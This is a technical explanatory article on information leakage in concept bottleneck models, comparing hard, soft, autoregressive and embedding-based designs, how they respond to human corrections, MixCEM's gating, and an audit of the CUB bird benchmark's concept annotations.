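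$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid c^{(m)}).$$

The exact sum covers every combination of concept values, and the 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Havasi and colleagues used 200 draws instead.

They compared hard and soft models on CUB and on the hospital records of 17,289 patients from MIMIC-III. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs move away from normal. They defined 22 concepts for it, such as "severe hypotension", which adds 3 to the score, and "mild fever", which adds 1. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model got all the concepts in a case right, and the percentage in which it got the label right.

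| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: all concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
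| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

When the concept weight fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of bird photographs with every concept right dropped from 47.9% to 0.1%, but label accuracy hardly changed. The model could evidently name the species without getting the concepts right. But this measure is strict. A model that got each concept right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would also get all 112 right in only 0.1% of photographs.

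On the birds, the hard model predicted concepts more accurately than the soft independent model (68.0% against 48.1%), but binary values probably had little to do with it. Both concept predictors learn from the same data with the same loss, but Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On the hospital records, where both had 20 passes, both reached a concept accuracy of 38.7%. The bird models also used different label predictors, a linear one for soft concepts and a network with a hidden layer for hard ones. The hospital records therefore give the fairer comparison, and there the hard model predicted the label slightly better than the soft independent model but worse than the sequential and joint ones.

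The models differed more clearly in their response to corrections. As Havasi and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with true values, one group at a time, the soft sequential and joint models quickly got worse, and they still mislabelled cases when every concept was correct. The hard models improved on both datasets, and the autoregressive one did best. The soft independent model also improved, which suggests that training the label predictor on true values matters more here than making the concepts binary.

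### Predicting concepts in sequence

Havasi and colleagues gave two reasons why hard models tend to predict labels less accurately than soft ones. First, the concept list may be incomplete, and only a soft model can leak the missing information. Second, an ordinary concept predictor treats the concepts as independent given the input, although some combinations are rare or impossible.

Suppose a blurred picture shows either a furry animal or a scaly one, with equal probability. The concept predictor correctly gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each. If the model samples the two concepts independently, a quarter of the samples have both fur and scales, and another quarter have neither. The label predictor's training data contained no such animals, so half of its predictions are arbitrary. A soft model avoids this problem because its label predictor can learn during training what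 a pair of 0.5s means.

The repair is an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts each concept from the input and from the concepts it has already drawn:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}).$$

Now the model draws "fur" first. If the draw is 1, the probability of scales falls to 0, and if it is 0, the probability of scales rises to 1, so the two draws always describe a possible animal. In practice, each concept has its own small network, which receives the earlier concepts and the features the main network computes from the input.

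Corrections need an extra step, because a person may correct a concept late in the sequence. If a user confirms that the animal has scales, the model has already drawn a value for fur. It therefore weights each draw by the probability that it would have given to the user's answer:

$$w_m = \prod_{k \in I} p\big(c_k^{(m)} \mid x, c_1^{(m)}, \ldots, c_{k-1}^{(m)}\big),$$

where I is the set of corrected concepts. Draws with fur get a weight of 0, since the model considers scales impossible on a furry animal, and draws without fur get a weight of 1. The weighted average then contains only scaly animals without fur, so one correction has settled both concepts.

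Predicting concepts in sequence raised label accuracy on the hospital records from 46.6% to 48.5%, above every soft model. On the birds, it brought the hard model within 1 percentage point of the best joint model. The bird model got all the concepts right almost as often as it got the species right (81.4% and 81.7%). This is expected when all birds of a species share the same concept values, because a consistent combination of concepts nearly determines the species.

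*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tested the autoregressive model again with concept lists that left out relevant information. In one test, models had to name an object's shape from concepts that described other features of the image. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, although the concepts contain little information about shape. The autoregressive hard model was right only 24.2% of the time, though it predicted the concepts just as accurately. This is some of the clearest evidence that binary values block leakage. The hard model also responded better to corrections on the datasets where the concepts were informative.

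The hard model still contained the surplus information. Almudévar and colleagues examined the values it uses to compute its concepts, before it converts them to 0s and 1s. They estimated how much these values reduce uncertainty about relevant features missing from the concept list, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The reduction in the shape test was 28.2%, compared with 28.1% for the ordinary model, and the two models were also about equal on the other four datasets. Drawing binary values keeps this information from the label predictor but doesn't remove it from the concept predictor.

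### A side channel for what is missing

Predicting concepts in sequence can't make up for an incomplete list. For that, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of extra binary values, z, which have no names and no annotations. They used 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. Training rewards the model for accurate named concepts and for a correct label given the true concepts and z:

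$$\max_{g,f}\; \sum_i \Big[ \log p(c_i \mid x_i) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x_i)}\, p(y_i \mid c_i, z) \Big].$$

The label predictor is trained on true concept values here, so training favors using them and taking only the remaining information from z.

A user can also switch the side channel off. A small additional network learns to guess z from the named concepts alone, and the model averages over its guesses. The label then depends only on the named concepts, at some cost in accuracy. Comparing the model's performance in the two modes gives a completeness score for the concept list:

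$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)} = \frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C) + I(Y;X \mid C)}.$$

The score is the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts hold. For cats and dogs with "fur" and "tail", it is 0. In the three-number problem with one concept missing, the two remaining concepts hold half a bit of the label's 1 bit, so it is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the input adds nothing to the true concepts. To estimate it, Havasi and colleagues replaced each quantity with the entropy of the label minus a measured loss:

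$$\text{completeness} \approx \frac{H(Y) - L_{\text{without } z}}{H(Y) - L_{\text{with } z}}.$$

If the side channel z fails to pick up the missing information, the two losses will be similar and the estimate will make the list look complete when it isn't.

When Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups, the side channel closed the accuracy gap between the hard and joint models. With the channel off, accuracy matched that of a hard model trained without one. The completeness score rose to 1 as they added groups. On the bird data, it reached 1 before species predictions from the true concepts had reached their best accuracy. This can happen when adding a concept improves predictions from the true values but the photograph doesn't show that concept, as with the belly of a bird seen from behind.

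Corrections still worked in models with a side channel. On the hospital records, such models trained on part of the concept list responded to corrections exactly like a model trained on all of it. On the birds, they responded less well with only one or two concept groups, but soon caught up as the number grew. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would carry the whole label and make corrections useless, and these results count against that worry for this design. They don't guarantee that corrections will help, however, since Verghese and colleagues later proved that correcting a concept while the side channel stays fixed can make predictions worse.

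Whether a model with a side channel still leaks depends partly on how leakage is defined. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the side channel itself as leakage, because it lets information about the label bypass the concepts. That information is no longer mixed into a value called "fur", but a user still can't tell what it is. Havasi and colleagues suggested inspecting the side channel's values for recognisable concepts, which could then be added to the concept list. They accepted that other values may have no interpretation.

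These additions slow training. The approximate totals below are the reported time per pass multiplied by the number of passes, on one graphics processor.

| Model | Hospital records | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 8 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Hard | 9 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| Hard, autoregressive | 58 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Hard, autoregressive, with side channel | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

The relative increase in computation is largest for the hospital records, where the basic networks are small. For the bird data, much of the increase comes from the larger number of passes.

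### Binary concepts without meaning

The best-known evidence against hard concepts is the random-concept experiment Mahinpei and colleagues ran in 2021. They trained models to tell odd digits from even ones, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, with 500 of each for training and up to 500 of each for testing. To create a concept, they gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1 and added up the weighted pixel values. The concept was true if the total fell below a random threshold. The table shows parity accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

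| Number of random concepts | Binary values | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

With 100 binary concepts not chosen for the task, the model was 78.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that leakage "may always be an issue" whatever form the concepts take. They added that digit images vary in relatively few ways, so a modest number of binary concepts can capture much of that variation.

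The concepts may be less meaningless than they seem. Every pixel weight is positive, so each weighted total mostly reflects how much ink the image contains, and each concept roughly means "this digit has less than a certain amount of ink". A 0 or a 6 generally has more ink than a 1 or a 7, so these concepts are relevant to parity in this set of digits. This overlap between concepts would also explain why the binary values stop improving at about 78%, because more thresholds on nearly the same quantity add little. Using both positive and negative weights would have tested arbitrary concepts better.

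Even so, the experiment shows that good label accuracy from binary concepts is no evidence that the concepts are the right ones. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that add a concept layer to a network after training. Layers with random weights did only slightly worse than layers with learned concepts, and as the random layers grew, their accuracy approached that of a network with no concept layer. The concept values in these layers were continuous, so the result concerns concept layers in general, not binary concepts in particular.

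### How much fits into 112 bits

Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so eight binary values are enough to give every species its own code. Even when rounded to 0 or 1, the 112 bird concepts can hold up to 112 bits, far more than a code for the label needs.

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out such a code. If training turned 8 of the 112 concepts into a code for the species and left the other 104 perfectly accurate, and the 8 coded values matched the true ones half the time, average concept accuracy would be 96.4%. Almudévar and colleagues measured between 95.8% and 96.5% for all the concept-based models they trained on CUB, so accuracy alone can't establish whether those models contained a code.

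Networks do use binary values this way when training rewards it. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) describes an image classifier with unnamed nodes that output only 0 or 1. For pictures of deer, most nodes were nearly always 1 or nearly always 0, with about half in each group, so the pattern worked like a label for "deer". The researchers found no such pattern when they rounded an ordinary network's values after training.

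The binary concepts in Havasi and colleagues' hard model can carry just as much extra information, but training doesn't encourage this, because labels play no part in training the concept predictor. The predictor's mistakes can still depend on the label. Suppose that every cat in a collection faces away from the camera and every dog faces towards it, which hides the dog's tail. The concept predictor may then predict a tail for the cats and none for the dogs. All the animals have tails, so the true value carries no information about the species, while the predicted value carries 1 bit. A label predictor trained only on the true values can't have learned to use that bit, but it would quickly learn to if it were retrained on the predicted binary values.

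### A dispute about definitions

Much of the disagreement over hard models comes from different definitions of leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it as information about the label that soft concepts contain and hard ones lack, so by their definition hard concepts can't leak. Makonnen and colleagues define it by comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) counts any unintended information that reaches the label predictor, including information from binary concepts that are irrelevant to the class. The three definitions give different results for the hidden tails and the ink concepts.

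| Definition | Tails hidden on every dog | Ink concepts that predict parity |
|---|---|---|
| Ragkousis and Parbhoo | No leakage | No leakage |
| Makonnen and colleagues | 1 bit | No leakage, if the values are true |
| Sun and colleagues | Leakage | Leakage |

Makonnen and colleagues cite the random concepts as proof that hard concepts leak, "albeit weaker" than soft ones. Their measure doesn't support this, because it subtracts the information the true concept values give about the label, and the true answer to "does this digit use little ink?" already gives a good deal of information about parity.

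Parisini and colleagues state that hard models have no leakage by definition, because the concept predictor learns without the label and passes on only binary values. Training therefore cannot create a code for the label, but the predictor's mistakes can still carry information about it. In the example with the hidden tails, their CTL score would be 1, its maximum. They found CTL and ICL scores close to zero for hard models on all the datasets they tested, which suggests that such mistakes carried little extra information there. Their intervention score is less useful as evidence, since it equals 0 by construction for a successfully trained hard model.

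*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites 2021 research as finding that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones. That year's parity experiment showed the opposite, with the probabilities more informative than the binary values at every number of concepts.

Sun and colleagues' definition covers the most for someone who wants to understand a prediction, but it is the hardest to apply because someone has to decide which concepts are relevant to each class. Comparison with true values is easier to measure and fits the usual meaning of leakage. A separate problem remains, because a concept list can predict the label well for reasons unrelated to how an expert would reason, and neither binary values nor perfect concept predictions would help with that.

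### What rounding throws away

Lockhart and colleagues agree that rounding concepts stops leakage. In one of their digit tests, the model has to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4", this time with all ten digits. About a fifth of the images are 3s or 4s, and for these the concepts determine the answer. The other eight digits are evenly split between odd and even, so the true concepts allow at most about 60% accuracy. Rounded concepts gave 59.6%, almost exactly that limit, while soft ones gave 64.2%.

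They object that rounding also discards the model's uncertainty. Findings with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, so the label predictor can't give the less certain one less weight. As a compromise, they average the rounded results of many dropout runs, which keeps much of the uncertainty but little information about the distance from the decision boundary.

The order of rounding and averaging matters. When Lockhart and colleagues averaged the probabilities without rounding them first, accuracy in the parity test without 3s and 4s rose from chance to 64.9%, nearly as high as with ordinary soft concepts. The unrounded probabilities from each run still encode the distance, and averaging them preserves it.

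Havasi and colleagues also keep the uncertainty, but they average the label predictor's outputs over possible concept values, whereas Lockhart and colleagues average the concept values and give that average to the label predictor. In the dataset with two coinciding clusters, the true concept carries no information about the label, so the method of Havasi and colleagues could do no better than 50%. Lockhart and colleagues reached 95.2% there only because their label predictor used uncertainty about the concept to predict the label. They consider this a legitimate use of uncertainty, but it would count as leakage in a comparison with true concept values.

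Mahinpei and colleagues give another reason to keep the soft values, at least during development. If the soft values predict the label much better than the binary ones, the concept list may be irrelevant to the task, or an expert may need to split some concepts into finer ones. A designer can use a soft model for this comparison and still give users a hard one.

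## Why can correcting a concept make the prediction worse?

A correction replaces a concept's predicted value with the true one. The predicted value may also have carried extra information about the label, which the label predictor then loses. The new value and the uncorrected ones can also form a combination that never occurred in training.

Both effects appear in the cat and dog classifier, whose label predictor computes the probability of "cat" as σ(300 × (fur − tail)). For a picture of a dog, the model outputs 0.93 for fur and 0.95 for tail. The table shows what happens when a person correctly confirms that the dog has these features.

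| Confirmed by the person | Fur | Tail | Difference | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.2% |
| Fur | 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 | over 99.99% |
| Tail | 0.93 | 1 | −0.07 | almost 0% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Confirming both features erases the code, so the model's prediction is no better than a guess. Confirming fur alone is worse, because the model then predicts the wrong animal with near certainty. In training, the fur and tail values never differed by more than 0.02, and the weight of 300 suited gaps of that size, but the correction creates a gap of 0.05 in the wrong direction. The person means "this animal certainly has fur", but the label predictor has learned to treat a fur value above the tail value as evidence of a cat.

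Confirming the tail alone further raises the model's confidence in the right answer, for an equally bad reason. For a cat, the effects of the two corrections are reversed. If people confirm one feature at random, accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 50%, and it stays there after the second correction. The average label loss, however, peaks after the first correction, rising from 0.002 to about 7.5 nats, and drops to 0.69 after the second.

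Even without leakage, a correction can make the prediction worse by giving the label predictor an unfamiliar combination of concept values. For the blurred picture of an animal with either fur or scales, a soft model correctly gives both concepts a probability of 0.5. If a person confirms the scales, the label predictor receives 0.5 for fur and 1 for scales, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Verghese and colleagues point out that the same mismatch can occur between corrected concepts and a side channel that the correction leaves unchanged.

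### What a fall in accuracy shows

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as surplus accuracy:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{Acc}_{\text{model}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{best}},\; 0),$$

where Acc_best is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from the true concepts. In a model that passes on one number per concept and has no side channel, Λ is also the least accuracy that a full set of corrections must cost. Once a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives only true values, so it can't do better than Acc_best. For the cats and dogs, Λ is 50 percentage points, which is exactly what the corrections take away.

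If a single-number model makes up for missing concepts by leaking, correcting its concepts therefore removes the accuracy it gained from the leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this with 22 of the 112 bird concepts and with 9 of the 85 concepts in AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animals. Before any corrections, jointly trained logit models came closer than the other plain bottleneck models to the accuracy of a model designed to pass on extra information. But the more concepts the researchers corrected, the less accurate the logit models became. Havasi and colleagues had found a similar decline in soft sequential and joint models.

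*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports another case, in which correcting concepts made a model called CT-CBM less accurate on test data. Accuracy fell even though the researchers started with the concepts whose correction had most improved accuracy on validation data. The paper concludes that the model's concept values had carried signals about the label that the corrections overwrote.

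Parisini and colleagues say that poor performance under correction is a sign of leakage with "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity", meaning that a fall in accuracy always indicates leakage, but a model can leak without losing accuracy. In their small problem with two concepts, the hard model became steadily more accurate as they corrected its concepts, and the models with more leakage responded worse to correction.

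"Perfect" is too strong if it includes partial corrections, as the example of fur and scales shows, or wrong ones. The inference is safest when someone has corrected all the concepts with reliable values and a separate label predictor trained on true concepts does well. The intervention score compares the model's performance after correction with that predictor's.

Experiments with real people are harder to interpret. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants made two or three corrections on average. These often made the concept values more accurate, but label accuracy fell in a study with experts and in one where lay people used an accurate model. It rose or held steady only when lay people used an inaccurate model. Leakage could partly explain these results, but so could human error or the mix of corrected and predicted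 values that remains after a few corrections.

The poor sensitivity is easy to demonstrate. Add a third concept, "retractable claws", which cats have and dogs lack, and let the label predictor use both the claws and the old code:

$$P(\text{cat}) = \sigma\big(300 \times (\hat{c}_{\text{fur}} - \hat{c}_{\text{tail}}) + 40 \times (\hat{c}_{\text{claws}} - 0.5)\big).$$

If the claws are visible, their term contributes −20 for a dog. Confirming fur now adds 15, which isn't enough to change the answer, and the model stays right under every combination of correct interventions. Testing it only on such pictures would not reveal the problem. But if grass hides the dog's paws and the claws get a probability of 0.5, their term is zero. The prediction then depends only on the code, and confirming fur makes the model predict "cat" again.

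### Why concept embedding models respond well

Concept embedding models (CEMs) leak heavily, yet corrections often improve their accuracy. Correcting a concept changes how the CEM mixes that concept's "present" and "absent" vectors. For example, if the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1, it mixes 10% of the "present" vector with 90% of the "absent" vector. If a person then marks the concept as present, the model uses only the "present" vector.

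Both vectors depend on the image, so either can carry extra information, and a correction that switches between them needn't erase it. Suppose the first entry of each fur vector represents fur and the second represents the species, with 5 for a cat and −5 for a dog. For a dog with a fur probability of 0.93, the label predictor receives

$$0.93 \times (1, -5) + 0.07 \times (0, -5) = (0.93, -5).$$

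Confirming fur changes this to (1, −5). Even the false correction "no fur" gives (0, −5), so the information about the species remains either way. The limit Acc_best no longer applies, because even after a full correction the label predictor still receives more than the true concepts.

That explains why corrections needn't make predictions worse. They improve predictions largely because of a training method called RandInt, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced with the CEM in 2022. During training, RandInt replaces each concept's predicted probability with the true value in a random quarter of cases. For the 112 bird concepts, that means about 28 simulated corrections per photograph.

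The label predictor thus learns from the kind of input that corrections will later produce. When a concept is present and RandInt sets its probability to 1, the "absent" vector also has no effect on the prediction, so the label loss adjusts only the "present" vector. More frequent simulated corrections brought little further benefit and slightly reduced accuracy when nobody intervenes.

CEMs responded much less to corrections when trained without RandInt. With it, they could outperform single-number models even after many corrections, as they did in a test on photographs of celebrities. Eight facial attributes determined the label in that test, but the concept list contained only six. Once someone has corrected all the concepts, a single-number model can't pass on information about the other two attributes, but a CEM's vectors can.

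RandInt made single-number models worse on the same faces and only slightly better on the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain that these models have no spare capacity, so random replacement may teach the label predictor to rely less on each concept. If the concept list is complete, replacing values more often makes the training more like independent training, which tends to help.

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises RandInt for treating all concepts as equally likely to be corrected and for penalising a wrong label equally no matter how many concepts have been corrected. The paper's model, IntCEM, learns which concepts to request corrections for. It trains on simulated sequences of corrections, with a larger penalty for a wrong label after a longer sequence.

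A CEM can also respond only weakly to corrections. On CUB, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that true concept values helped a CEM less than they helped an ordinary bottleneck model. Entirely false values also hurt the CEM less than they hurt LDCBM, the paper's own model. Both results fit the idea that part of the CEM's answer bypasses the concepts, but according to the paper, they don't measure leakage directly.

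Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented a CEM's tolerance of a few false corrections as an advantage, because human experts make mistakes. They suggested that the model tolerates these errors because even the wrong vector holds useful information about the label. But this tolerance makes it harder to test whether the answer depends on a concept such as fur, because misstating the concept may have little effect on the answer.

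### What the vectors contain

Parisini and colleagues looked for leakage in the mixed vectors that reach a CEM's label predictor by measuring what share of the label's entropy each vector accounts for and comparing this share between CEMs. They couldn't use their CTL score because estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the information in a yes-or-no concept from that in a 16-entry vector is misleading.

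Models whose vectors contained more information about the label were more accurate, but concept accuracy had no such relationship with label accuracy. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed up to 90% of the bird concepts, a CEM's label accuracy hardly changed. If the CEM had relied mainly on the named concepts, removing them should have had a larger effect.

The vectors also contained information about other concepts. In the three-number problem, the vectors for the first concept formed clusters that matched the values of the other two. More frequent simulated corrections and a higher concept weight both increased this information, even while the displayed probabilities leaked less. A user who checked only the probabilities could conclude that stronger concept training had stopped the leakage, when much of the information had moved into the vectors.

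Parisini and colleagues also identified what they call alignment leakage. A correct intervention always selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the image, the "present" vector if the concept is present and the "absent" vector if it isn't. Training with simulated corrections can therefore reward a model for putting more information about the label into the matching vector than into the other one.

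To measure this, they compared how informative each kind of vector is on images where it matches and on images where it doesn't:

$$A = \big(\tilde{I}^{+}_{\text{match}} - \tilde{I}^{+}_{\text{mismatch}}\big) + \big(\tilde{I}^{-}_{\text{match}} - \tilde{I}^{-}_{\text{mismatch}}\big).$$

Here Ĩ is the average share of the label's entropy that the vectors account for, and + and − stand for "present" and "absent". If the shares are 0.60 and 0.50 for the "present" vectors and 0.55 and 0.50 for the "absent" ones, the differences are 0.10 and 0.05, so A is 0.15. Labels may be easier to predict on images that contain the concept. Adding the two differences helps cancel this effect, because those images count as matches for the "present" vectors and mismatches for the "absent" ones.

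The score was clearly above zero on CUB and the three-number problem, and it was higher when the concept weight and the rate of simulated corrections were high. It was not above zero on the skin images or the two sets of computer-drawn shapes, so alignment leakage can't be the general reason CEMs respond well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues offer it as one possible reason, alongside heavy leakage into both vectors.

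Where leakage does occur in a concept embedding model (CEM), a correction can improve the prediction for a reason unrelated to the concept's meaning. For example, when a person tells the model that a bird has a red wing, her correction may select a vector that already contained more information about the species. She may then wrongly think that the red wing led the model to the right species. Good performance under correction is therefore weak evidence that a CEM bases its predictions on the meaning of its concepts.

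### Leakage poisoning

Information that remains after a correction helps only if it is reliable. In the two-entry example, suppose camera noise changes the species entry for a dog from −5 to 3. A person can still see the dog and confirm that it has fur, but correcting the concept can't change the species entry, so the corrected vector is (1, 3), which indicates a cat.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this failure "leakage poisoning" when it occurs on inputs unlike the training data. They corrupted test images by changing up to 10% of the pixel values to the minimum or maximum. Even with every concept corrected, a CEM was much less accurate on the noisy images than on clean ones.

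An ordinary soft model didn't have this problem. Correcting all its concepts replaces every value with a constant, so the label predictor receives the same numbers whether or not the image is noisy. The accuracy on noisy and clean images therefore converged as more concepts were corrected. In the CEM, the vectors for noisy and clean images remained visibly different even after all the concepts had been corrected.

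Human help should be most useful when the image is poor. A radiologist may be able to read a noisy X-ray that the model gets wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability, which requires that, after a person supplies some concepts, the model be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts. A poisoned CEM can fail this standard, in which case ignoring the image and predicting from the supplied concepts alone would be more accurate.

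If the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model needs some information that doesn't pass through the named concepts, and it must keep that information after a correction. But the same information can mislead the label predictor when the image is unusual.

### A gate for the extra information

Their proposed solution, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), reduces the extra information when the model is unsure of a concept. Each "present" or "absent" vector has a global part, which training fixes and which is the same for every image, and a residual part r(x), which the model computes from the particular image:

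$$\mathbf{c}_i^{\pm} = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

H is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. About 92% of the residual remains at a probability of 0.99, about 71% at 0.95, and none at 0.5. The idea comes from the observation that a CEM's concept predictions are more uncertain for noisy images. After training, MixCEM also uses validation data to adjust its probabilities so that they better reflect its uncertainty.

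The gate would be of little use if the label predictor couldn't work without the residuals. Training therefore adds a third term to the usual label and concept losses:

$$L = L_Y\big(y, f(\hat{\mathbf{c}})\big) + \lambda\, L_C(c, \hat{p}) + \lambda_p\, L_Y\big(y, f(\bar{\mathbf{c}})\big).$$

In the last term, the label predictor receives only the global vectors that the true concepts select, so training encourages it to predict well from the concepts alone. The procedure also drops residuals at random and simulates corrections as RandInt does. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 50 versions, each with different residuals dropped.

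On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM on the birds and slightly less accurate on the animals. The table gives label accuracy.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft bottleneck model, joint | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |
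| Network without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The differences were larger when the researchers combined noise with corrections. On the animals with nine concepts, MixCEM's accuracy was up to about 48% higher than a CEM's and 41% higher than IntCEM's. When the researchers shrank the test images to a quarter of their size instead of adding noise, and corrected all the concepts, MixCEM's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than both models'.

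The researchers also tested MixCEM on bird photographs with artificial backgrounds. The background helped to identify the species in training, but the researchers changed it for the test. When the concept list was incomplete and all its concepts were corrected, MixCEM's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than IntCEM's. The global vectors probably helped, because they can't change with the background.

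Among the models that pass on extra information, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. It failed to meet it on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of things like cars and cats, and briefly on the faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute both failures to unreliable concept annotations. When the concept list was incomplete, corrections didn't always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean images.

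The gate can fail if the model is confident about an unfamiliar image, because the residual then stays almost at full strength. Calibrating the model's probabilities on ordinary validation images doesn't guarantee that they will be well calibrated on unusual ones. A person also can't correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that some poisoned information may then get through.

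One test of MixCEM set the concept weight to 0, which removed the loss term that compares predicted concepts with the annotations. Corrections still raised accuracy substantially, as long as the loss kept the term that trains the label predictor on true concepts. A model can therefore respond well to corrections even if its training never compared its displayed concept values with the annotations.

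## How much of the accuracy on the bird benchmark comes from the concepts?

Concept bottleneck models trained on CUB commonly identify more than 70% of the test birds. In an audit published in October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues found that the concepts people had marked in each photograph support only about 37.5% accuracy. Much of the rest seems to come from other information about the species, which reaches the label predictor either alongside the concept scores or inside them.

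### Class-level and per-image labels

CUB's original annotations are per-image labels. For each photograph, one online worker marked attributes as present or absent and rated how certain they were of each mark. The workers weren't bird experts, and some attributes were hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues noted that one worker might call a belly red and another rufous (a reddish brown), so they took a majority vote within each species to produce class-level labels. They considered these labels mostly accurate, except where a part is hidden or where birds of one species differ by sex or age.

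The two kinds of label agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the marks that workers were sure of, about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84%. Some disagreements arise because the photograph doesn't show the relevant part, and others because the majority vote erases real variation or because workers made mistakes, such as marking belly and tail features when only the bird's head was in view. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a concept that is absent according to the class-level label. A hidden part would normally cause the opposite disagreement, so voting and worker error probably matter more.

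With class-level labels, a model that recognises the species can get all 112 concepts right without detecting any of them in the image. It only has to learn which concepts go with which species.

The audit contains signs that models do this. Saralajew and colleagues rounded a concept embedding model's concept predictions and found the species whose class-level profile differed from them in the fewest concepts. This closest profile differed in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts on average, whereas a worker's marks differ from the profile of the bird's own species in about 20. Choosing the species with the closest profile, without using a label predictor, gave the right answer for 70.5% of the photographs.

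Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can far exceed 82% concept accuracy only by using cues to the species. This is slightly too strong, because the figure would be higher than 82% without worker errors. A model that saw every visible concept correctly would agree with the class-level labels more often than the workers do. But if a photograph doesn't show a bird's belly, a model can get the belly colour right only by inferring it from something else.

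Class-level labels also affect tests of interventions. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that correcting every concept reduced the species error on CUB to 0%, while the error on a set of skin images stayed at about 29%. The result on CUB is expected, because a full set of corrections gives the label predictor the species' own profile. The paper also found that the common practice of entering 0 for any concept that the photograph doesn't show raised the species error more than sevenfold on photographs where the model already had every concept right. A black tern's wings are still black when they are out of sight, so entering 0 for "black wings" contradicts the profile that the label predictor has learned.

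People who use such a model face a similar difficulty. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied whether concept explanations help people identify sparrows, using only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were visible. Otherwise, participants would have seen concept predictions they could not check.

### Is the concept list complete?

Espinosa Zarlenga treats the 112 concepts as complete "by construction", because each species has its own concept profile. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does the same, using the name "CUB-Incomplete" only for a version with 22 concepts. This is correct for class-level labels, because the profile alone determines the species. But the concepts visible in a photograph may not be enough to identify the bird.

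To find out how much the per-image concepts reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear model, a small neural network and XGBoost to name it from the workers' marks alone. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy, against 0.5% for guessing. They therefore call CUB an incomplete concept set.

A model without concept leakage might exceed 37.5%. The concept labels contain errors and leave out detail. For example, they record whether a beak is curved, but not how curved it is. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as the centre of a range without exact limits.

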